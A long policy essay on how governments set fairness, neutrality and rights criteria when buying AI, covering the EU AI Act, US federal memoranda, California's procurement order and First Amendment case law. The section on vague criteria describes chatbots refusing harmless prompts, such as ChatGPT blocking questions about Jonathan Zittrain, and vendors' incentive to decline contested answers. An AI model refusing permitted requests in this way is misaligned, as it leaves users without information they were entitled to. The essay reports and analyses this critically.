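Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific harms they may suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The body then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need its approval. Article 27 also sets no level of harm that would rule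 a system out. An agency could record that its system will wrongly turn away 3% of disabled applicants and still comply with the article, though other laws might bar it from using the system.

These duties will not apply to systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also lets a public body reuse parts of its data protection assessment, and it lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as a person's ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

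How suppliers will show compliance is also unsettled. A company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Member states set the penalties for breaches, which can range from warnings to fines.

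The purchasing conditions are separate and voluntary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that a public body may attach to a contract, and the Commission does not treat it as its official position. A body that uses it now can impose by contract many of the duties that the law will not impose until December 2027 or later. The supplier must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. It must also document what it designed the system to optimise for and what trade-offs it made. Those two items would reveal more about a developer's value choices than most of the documents on the US memorandum's minimum list.

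The public body may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. If the audit finds defects, the supplier has a reasonable period to fix them before it is in default. The body pays for the auditor, but owes the supplier no fee for cooperating if the audit finds that the supplier failed in its duties.

The template leaves many of the hardest decisions open. Its annexes on accuracy and human oversight are blank forms for the buyer to fill in. Any risk that remains after testing must be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier", so unless the buyer sets its own thresholds, the supplier decides how much harm to the public is tolerable. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in procurement law, complained that the official commentary hardly explains how to put the clauses into practice. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for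 AI procurement*, he considered the 2025 update minor. His earlier post, *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, warned that the clauses would carry the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts.

Neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor the template requires a model to discuss politics even-handedly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, so a system that rejected claims from members of one party would be unlawful. That prohibition would not cover a chatbot that gave every visitor the same slanted account of tax policy, so an agency that objected to this would need to add its own contract term.

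### The US rules of 2024

The US government also included protections for rights in its AI rules before 2025. In March 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI, including systems they bought. Its September memorandum, M-24-18, covered purchasing. Neither memorandum regulated companies that did not sell to the government.

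M-24-10 imposed extra duties on agencies using AI that affected people's rights. Agencies had to assess the AI's impact, test it in realistic conditions, consult the groups it affected and offer human review to people the AI had harmed. They also had to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or decreased equity. M-24-18 directed agencies to obtain the information they needed for this from vendors. An agency that could not meet the minimum practices had to stop using the system unless it obtained a waiver or an extension.

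President Trump revoked the executive order behind these rules on 20 January 2025. Three days later he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and ordered a revision of both memoranda. The budget office replaced them on 3 April with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The new memoranda kept impact assessments, testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact systems, but dropped the equity requirement. The unbiased AI principles followed in July. M-24-18 had applied to new solicitations for only eleven days, from 23 March, when it was replaced, so there is almost no evidence of how its contract terms would have worked.

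### California's order of March 2026

California is taking a different course from the federal government. On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which concerns the state's own purchasing. Companies would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026).

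Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest. Newsom gave state officials 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications that agencies might later put into contracts, so the order did not itself change any vendor's duties. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) suggests that the certifications could in effect regulate companies that want to sell to the state. This is plausible because a large developer may prefer one policy for all its customers to a separate one for California.

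An attestation is a form of disclosure, so a vendor with weak safeguards could comply by describing them honestly, unless officials also set a minimum standard. The proposed sanction is much tougher. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* reports that officials must recommend changes that would let California bar vendors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Requiring a court ruling would make it harder for officials to use this power against a company they merely dislike.

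Newsom also told the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply chain risk designations, and the state may disregard any that the officer considers improper. Newsom signed the order less than four weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* places vendors under competing federal and state requirements. A vendor can probably satisfy both governments most of the time, for example by testing its model for racial and political bias. But suppose the vendor discloses that it instructs its model to show a range of people when a user asks for a picture of a doctor. A Californian official might accept this as a safeguard against bias, while a federal official might call it an ideological judgment.

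### Three ways to separate standards from ideology

A critic who calls some of these requirements legitimate standards and others ideology needs a way to tell them apart. One proposal is to accept requirements about procedure and reject those about content. Another is to accept requirements based on legally protected rights and reject those based on a party's positions. A third is to accept only requirements that political opponents could also accept.

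| Requirement | Procedure or content? | Legal right or party position? | Could opponents accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values (China) | Content, with a detailed test procedure | Both, since the law adopts the party's position | Not those who want another political system |
| Rights assessment (EU, Article 27) | Procedure | Legal right | Mostly |
| No prohibited discrimination (EU model clauses) | Both | Legal right | Mostly, though they dispute its meaning |
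| Equity (US, 2024) | Both | Legal right in part | No; the next administration removed it |
| Attested safeguards (California) | Procedure | Legal right in part | Probably, if officials accept different kinds of safeguard |
| No "dogmas such as DEI" (US, 2025) | Content | Party position in part | Not as worded |
| Neutral answers by default (Energy Department, 2026) | Content | Neither | Mostly |

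Procedural requirements are attractive because a supplier can carry out a test or publish a document without adopting anyone's opinions, but they can still be political. The Chinese standard contains many procedures, including one in which testers draw 300 questions and count the refusals. An American agency could use the same method to check whether a model refuses to write racist abuse, so the politics depends on which questions are asked. Requirements about content can also be harmless, such as a duty to state the income limit correctly. Even a procedure with no political content affects where a developer puts its effort, since a company that must test for racial bias but not political bias will probably get better at avoiding racial bias. The distinction between procedure and content therefore shows how much freedom a supplier keeps, but not whether a requirement is ideological.

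Legal rights have a published text, courts interpret them, and they have often outlasted several changes of government. This explains why a ban on "discrimination prohibited under Union law" seems less partisan than a duty to avoid decreasing equity, which went beyond what US law required. But a ruling party can write its positions into law. China's constitution has mentioned both core socialist values and the leadership of the Communist Party since 2018. To exclude the Chinese requirement, a critic has to add that people must have been free to campaign against the law and that courts must be able to rule against the government. Those are good conditions, but they are about how a country makes its laws and would apply to any requirement, whatever its content.

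This line also puts some innocent requirements on the wrong side. No law entitles visitors to a benefits website to even-handed answers about taxes, yet an agency that asks for such answers is hardly taking a party's side. A single document can also fall on both sides of the line. President Trump's July 2025 order lists racial discrimination, which US law already prohibits, alongside concepts such as unconscious bias, which it does not.

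The idea that opponents should be able to accept a requirement comes from the tradition of Rawls, which Gabriel applied to AI. In practice, an official can ask whether supporters of a requirement would still want it if their opponents wrote the tests. The change of government in 2025 came close to a trial of this idea. President Trump's officials were hostile to their predecessors' approach to AI and free to discard all of it. They kept the assessments, testing, human oversight and appeals, and removed equity. They may have kept some of these partly for convenience, but their decision is still good evidence that both sides could accept them.

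By this measure, a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" does badly because it names only one side's ideas. The budget office's wording does better because it omits the example. How it does in practice depends on whether officials look for conservative dogmas as hard as they look for progressive ones, and outsiders can judge that only if the tests are public.

China's requirement does worst. Someone like Liu Xiaobo could not accept it, because it treats his political position as an offence. Its defenders can answer that every state protects its constitutional order, that Germany's constitutional court may ban parties that seek to abolish democracy, and that Western models also refuse to help extremists. The comparison has some force, since all these rules exclude somebody. But a German citizen may call for the removal of the government and the repeal of almost any law, and the government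 cannot ban a party without persuading the court. In China, campaigning publicly against the requirement could itself violate it.

The test of acceptance cannot require every actual opponent to agree, because a racist could then veto a ban on discrimination, and a person who thinks the 2020 election was stolen could veto a requirement of accuracy. It has to count only reasonable opponents, and its weakness is that somebody must decide who is reasonable. It still does better than the other two proposals, because it distinguishes the Chinese requirement from the European ones and explains why both the equity duty and the DEI clause provoked so much opposition.

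### Disagreement about rights

A supporter of the Trump administration's rules can fairly reply that requiring AI to respect "rights" is no more neutral than requiring "neutrality". Almost everyone opposes discrimination, but people disagree about what it is. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that may contain errors. The agency receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 10% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's contain errors. The model appears to treat the groups equally, because in both it catches 80% of the faulty claims and half of the claims it flags are faulty.

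If p is the share of claims with errors, c the share of those that the model catches, and v the share of its flags that are right, then the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags is

f = c × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

For group A this is 0.8 × 0.1/0.9 × 1 ≈ 8.9%, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 1 = 20%. People in group B who filled in their forms correctly are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group A. If the agency makes f equal, then c or v must differ between the groups, so the model will either catch a smaller share of one group's errors or flag one group correctly more often than the other. This conflict is unavoidable as long as the groups' error rates differ and the model makes mistakes.

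Governments disagree on such questions. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless there is a good justification. In the United States, President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing similar rules, on the view that equality means treating individuals alike and not comparing results between groups. Rights can also conflict. To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity, which privacy law protects. The EU's legislators settled that conflict in 2026 by calling bias correction a "substantial public interest" and allowing developers to process such data for it under strict conditions. Someone who cares more about privacy could reasonably have decided otherwise.

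Requirements based on rights therefore contain political choices, and an agency that presents them as purely technical is mistaken. They are still less ideological than a duty to uphold the ruling party's values. A European agency that fills in the blank annexes of the model clauses has to choose between measures of fairness, and people who dislike its choice can criticise it, sue or vote for a government that will choose differently. A Chinese developer has no comparable way to challenge the rules on which questions its model must refuse.

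## Whether a government may set ideological criteria for the AI it buys

People who dislike the values in a government's AI contracts can vote or sue, but they can also ask whether officials should have put values there at all. The case that officials may do so has four premises:

1. A buyer may specify what it buys.
2. A model's values are a feature of the product.
3. Elected officials answer to the public for the tools the state uses.
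4. If the government does not specify a model's values, the supplier chooses them.

If all four hold, a government may specify its models' values, and it also has to defend a decision to leave them unspecified.

### Objections to the premises

Nobody would object if a benefits agency ordered a chatbot that answers in Spanish, but constitutions limit governments in ways that do not apply to other customers. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, notes that most Americans would balk at a public school that refused to hire Republicans. Supporters of ideological criteria can reply that the criteria apply to the product rather than the supplier, and that the same school may reject a history textbook for its slant. That answers the objection as long as officials judge the model and ignore its maker's politics.

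An agency can specify even-handedness in the AI it buys and then test for it, as buyers often do with things that a supplier can only approximate, such as a van's fuel consumption. The agency has to allow for measurement error. It also has to check for side effects, because nobody can order one value separately from the others. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, models changed their answers on subjects that the training never mentioned, so a developer who adjusts one value may disturb others.

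Voters can hold officials accountable only for what voters can see. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, complains that the public has no insight into the "government versions" of AI that companies may have supplied, or into the government's own test results. A governing party could also order a chatbot that praises its record, and voters who relied on it would judge the government using information the government had shaped. A supporter of ideological criteria can point out that ministries already run press offices, which everyone knows to be partial. That comparison works only if the chatbot's users know what the agency ordered, so the accountability argument supports published criteria much better than secret ones.

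Wisconsin illustrates the fourth premise. Judges there used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. When Eric Loomis challenged his sentence, the courts could not work out how the program used gender. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about how it should use gender, and they conclude that the vendor decided. A supplier may still be constrained when the contract is silent, because the law applies and a company that sells to millions of people has reason not to annoy half of them. But Wisconsin law already prohibited the use of gender in sentencing, and nobody could tell whether the vendor had complied.

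Even if all four premises hold, they do not distinguish a duty to state the income limit correctly from a duty to praise the president. A supporter also needs a premise about which criteria serve the public as a whole. *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* (Rozenshtein, 2025) offers one. It considers "strong" neutrality, a view from nowhere, unattainable, but defends a "weak" kind, in which a model makes clear when it is taking a firm, unsolicited stance on a contested issue. A government acting for the whole public can reasonably want weak neutrality.

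Commentators disagree about whether the July 2025 order requires weak neutrality. Rozenshtein thinks it mostly does, though he calls its mention of DEI gratuitous. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Jewish World Review, objects that the order rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicts that officials will use the order to make companies adopt the administration's views on subjects such as climate change.

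### Spillover to the public's AI

A purchasing rule is supposed to affect only what the government buys. If a developer meets the rule by changing the model all its customers use, the rule also affects the answers its other customers get. The Brennan Center gives the example of a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change for an assignment and gets much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee evaluating grant applications.

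There is little public evidence on how often developers keep a separate version for the government. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a family of models for national security agencies, and said that these models refused less often when handling classified material. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude that year. Hickok quotes the government as saying that models on USAI.gov, a shared platform for agencies, have no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers". So civilian agencies probably often use something close to the commercial product.

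Whether a developer makes a separate version depends largely on cost. A developer that earns $5 billion a year from private customers might have to spend $3 million a year to tune and test a federal version. If applying the federal criteria to everyone would lose it 0.1% of its private revenue, or $5 million, the separate version is cheaper. If it would lose only 0.02%, or $1 million, the developer saves $2 million by changing the model for everyone. The federal criteria are therefore most likely to spill over to private customers when most of them would not notice the change and so would be unlikely to complain. A small developer with private revenue of $50 million would lose only $50,000 at the higher rate, so it would hardly ever pay for a separate version.

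Rozenshtein gives two reasons to worry less. First, the order targets values that developers intentionally encode, mostly in post-training, and making several post-trained versions of one base model is feasible but not trivial. Second, vendors can comply through disclosure, without changing any model. The Energy Department's stricter clause has since weakened this second point.

GSA's March draft also limited spillover by stating that its neutrality requirement did not oblige anyone to retrain a model. A vendor could then comply with a system prompt that only government users receive. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union and four other groups also signed, objects that this line made the requirement technically unenforceable. A system prompt leaves the public's model unchanged, but it may be too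 weak to remove a political lean that post-training introduced.

Governments sometimes want their purchases to affect other buyers. A large order for electric vans may lower their price for everyone, and few people mind. Influencing the political information that AI gives the public is different because voters use that information to judge the government buying the AI.

### Vague criteria and cautious suppliers

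Neither the order nor GSA's October clause defines "ideological". The National Fair Housing Alliance looked the word up and found a definition that covers anything relating to a particular set of ideas or beliefs. Under that definition, a ban on ideological judgments would exclude the president's "America First" platform, as well as free speech and due process.

A vendor that cannot tell which answers would violate the government's criteria has good reason to avoid any that might. If one answer on a contested subject has a one-in-a-million chance of costing the vendor a $4 million order, its expected cost is $4, far more than the vendor earns by giving it. Declining to answer costs the vendor almost nothing, since the user bears the loss.

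The Brennan Center describes how crude such avoidance can be. OpenAI once filtered the names of certain people, and ChatGPT refused prompts about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but answered when the user added his middle initial. A filter on "climate change" would also miss "global warming" and "greenhouse gases", and users would not know which words to avoid. Caution may also affect useful work, such as companies' tests for demographic bias. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that officials could treat these tests as ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require them.

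No developer is known to have removed accurate material because of the order, though outsiders would struggle to detect such a removal. But vendors know what kind of answer can annoy an official. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025) reports that Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism. The attorney general complained that the chatbots disregarded "objective historical facts", but such a ranking also depends on judgement.

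Defenders of the order can reply that contracts often use general terms, such as "reasonable efforts", and that vendors can ask the contracting officer what a term means. The vagueness objection is also weaker in law than in practice, because US courts tolerate more vagueness when the government spends money than when it punishes people. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let a federal agency consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants.

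The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026 advises buyers to define key terms in their contracts and supplies standard wording that each part of the department may adapt (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A bidder for one contract will have a clearer idea of what that contract requires, but a developer that sells to both the Army and the Navy may have to satisfy two definitions of the same term.

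Vague terms also let officials be lenient with a supplier they like. Hickok, whose organisation was one of several that complained to the White House budget office, argues that xAI's Grok breaches the order because it has produced talking points used by Holocaust deniers and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The government nevertheless expanded its use of Grok. Without a public standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials judged that xAI had fixed the faults or whether they never checked.

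### Reversal by the next administration

The argument for setting criteria applies to every government, so if one president may exclude "dogmas such as DEI", a successor could exclude "dogmas such as nationalism". Supporters of the order can answer that their opponents set such criteria first, in the equity rules of 2024, and that an election reversed those rules, as elections should. This is a fair answer to anyone who welcomed the equity rules but rejects the order on principle.

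Frequent reversals still cause problems. Visitors to the benefits website would see the chatbot's account of the same subject change after each election, and they might also stop believing what it says about the income limit. Developers would have to redo their post-training and tests for each new set of criteria, or keep several versions of the model.

A party that thinks far enough ahead might prefer not to use the power. Suppose that setting the criteria is worth 1 to the party in office and costs the other party 2. A party that expects to hold office for a share p of the time then gains on average

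p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

This is positive only if p is more than two thirds. Two evenly matched parties would both lose 0.5 on average and would do better with criteria that neither wanted to repeal. But the party in office gains immediately and its losses come later, perhaps under different leaders, so it has little reason to hold back unless something binds both sides.

### Values set without public debate

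Before a US agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. A court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from the comment requirement, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract award. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that these contracting rules do not suit machine learning, because choosing which errors to prefer or what data to train on amounts to making policy. They cite a study that asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and details of its development.

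Their argument applies to both sides of the dispute about ideological criteria. An agency avoids public debate whether it lets the vendor choose a model's values or writes its own values into the contract without consulting anyone.

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, makes a related case against "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that sign it, is made without the public deliberation that goes into a statute, and is less durable. After a public backlash to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted new domestic surveillance terms on X within three days of the agreement. The backlash may have improved the terms, but Congress and the courts had no part in setting them.

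GSA can say that it consulted the public, since it dropped the neutrality duty after two rounds of comments. This is fairly close to what Mulligan and Bamberger recommend. But JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* notes that the first round used a process for updating GSA's standing contracts instead of formal rulemaking, and at first allowed comments only until 20 March. The October clause also took effect before the formal process. That process will include another comment period, according to Will. Both rounds of comments came too late to affect the two principles, which the president had already set by executive order.

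A supporter of purchasing rules can add that formal rulemaking often takes more than a year, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of formal rules, but a weaker reason to skip debate on what neutrality means, since that question does not change with each new model.

### What US free-speech law allows

The First Amendment generally stops the government from restricting speech because of its viewpoint, but it lets the government choose its own message. Both principles may apply when an agency buys a model to communicate with the public. Edwards (2025), writing about conditions on university funding, calls the law in this area a "doctrinal quagmire".

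The government's best precedent is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed it to fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. A clinic could still offer that counselling in a separate project with other money. Rozenshtein argues that the unbiased AI principles similarly specify the product the government pays for. The benefits chatbot also speaks for the agency, which may decide what its own website tells people. The comparison with *Rust* is weaker if a developer cannot afford a separate version for its other customers, because it then has no equivalent of the clinic's separate project.

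In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That condition governed what the groups said everywhere, including in work they paid for themselves. A contract that required a developer to make its public chatbot neutral, as well as the one it sells to the government, would probably fail for the same reason. It is a harder case if the developer changes its public chatbot only to save money, since the government has not demanded the change.

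The Court also held, in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for what they say, although judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer. The case involved a trash hauler who said that a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers companies bidding for a first contract. The government's motive is often hard to prove, and the two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

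The government has less freedom when it pays for other people's speech. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a state university that paid for student publications could not exclude a Christian one. FIRE explains that the fund existed to help students express their own messages. A model that a state university buys to help students write essays is closer to that fund than to the benefits chatbot.

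| What officials do | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Require balanced answers from the benefits chatbot | *Rust* | Lawful |
| Require the vendor to change its public chatbot too | *Alliance for Open Society* | Unlawful |
| End a contract because the vendor's chief executive criticised the president | *Umbehr* | Unlawful, unless the government's interests as a customer outweigh the speech |
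| Exclude some viewpoints from a model that students use for their own essays | *Rosenberger* | Doubtful |
| Require balanced answers from every chatbot on the market | *303 Creative* | Probably unlawful, if outputs are speech |

### Are a model's answers protected speech?

Several of these results depend on whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Rozenshtein thinks it probably does, either because the answers are the developer's speech or because users have a right to receive them. The courts have not settled the question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

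The case for protecting training choices is stronger for some choices than for others. A developer that tells raters how to judge answers about abortion is acting somewhat like a newspaper editor, while splitting a training run across thousands of chips expresses nothing. Many choices, such as the size of the drift penalty described earlier, fall in between.

Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The designer argued that custom websites express values in a way that ready-made ones do not. If that reasoning extends to AI, a model version built for the government is more like a custom website than an off-the-shelf model is. Making separate versions would then worsen the compelled-speech problem, even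 though it solves the spillover problem. But Colorado's law applied to every such business, while a developer can avoid a purchasing rule by not selling to the government.

If a model's answers are not speech, developers lose most of their argument from *Alliance for Open Society*, and Congress could also regulate chatbots' political content much more freely. If the answers are speech, regulating that content directly is nearly impossible, so a government will be more tempted to use purchasing to influence what chatbots tell people.

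### Lawsuits so far

Nobody is known to have sued over the July 2025 order itself. Companies can comply with it cheaply and have little reason to antagonise a large customer. Jain thought a First Amendment challenge would depend on how officials carried out the order, and they have not publicly penalised anyone under it.

The closest test is a different order, issued in 2026, which requires federal contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". An association of university diversity officers and two minority trade associations sued. LexBlog reports that they argue the order makes them suppress their own speech or give up contracts, and that it is not closely connected to efficient purchasing. They also claim that its terms are unconstitutionally vague, according to Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. Twenty attorneys general filed their own case in June, and Vermont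 Business Magazine's *AG Clark brings lawsuit challenging Trump mandates on federal contractors* (2026) reports that they object to rushed and confusing contract terms. The administration replied that the order falls within "well-settled law", according to Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*.

In October a federal judge in Maryland refused to block the contractor order, finding that its critics had not shown a likely violation of free speech, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The ruling makes a challenge to the AI order look harder, because the contractor order reaches further into a company's own conduct. But the government can defend the contractor order as a ban on discrimination, much of which is illegal anyway. That defence would not work for the AI order's list of concepts, because it is legal to believe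 in unconscious bias or to build a model that discusses it.

### Proposed remedies

Five remedies have supporters, and each deals with some of the objections better than others.

| Remedy | Helps most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Spillover | The documents may lack detail |
| Criteria set by legislation | Reversal and lack of debate | Slow, and a majority can still choose partisan criteria |
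| Independent testing | Vagueness and favouritism | Somebody must choose the test |
| Public participation | Lack of debate | Takes time, and participants may not be typical |
| Several suppliers | Dependence on one company's values | A visitor still gets only one chatbot |

Disclosure interferes least with developers, because they can keep their values and describe them. Rozenshtein hopes it will also lead more companies to publish their system prompts, as Anthropic and xAI have done. Hickok doubts that agencies will learn enough from it. The budget office did not say how detailed a model card must be, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Users' complaints about a model also usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in the outcome.

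Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle the rules for military AI. A statute on political neutrality would last longer than an executive order, and legislators from both parties could debate its wording. The National Fair Housing Alliance would rather drop the neutrality principle and have contractors show that their systems comply with existing civil rights laws, which Congress passed and courts have interpreted for decades. Those laws would not help someone who gets a slanted account of tax policy, so this proposal replaces the aim of political neutrality with civil rights compliance.

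With independent testing, all suppliers, including those the government favours, would face the same questions. Hickok points out that the budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI requires independent evaluation, but its December memorandum on language models does not mention it. The Alliance asks for outside audits of civil rights compliance and publication of the results where appropriate. An auditor still has to decide which sense of neutrality to measure, so testing works best after a public body has chosen one.

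Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to assess a system's impact and involve the public before adopting it. They also propose "contestable design", in which a system exposes the settings that involve values and lets people challenge them. The benefits chatbot could show staff how strongly it discourages doubtful claims, and record who changed that setting and why. Agencies would need technical help to do this well. Mulligan and Bamberger suggested that central teams like 18F, a group of technologists inside GSA, could provide it, but GSA closed 18F in March 2025. A Jotwell review of work by Sanchez-Graells reports a similar concern from Britain, that public buyers are badly placed to turn principles such as fairness into workable contract terms.

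Buying from several developers has been cheap so far. Hickok reports that xAI offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each under an 18-month contract, and that OpenAI charged $1 under a contract that ran until August 2026. At such prices, an official drafting a policy paper can put the same question to three models and compare the answers. But this helps only if the models differ, and they will give much the same answer if every supplier has to train towards the same ideological criteria.
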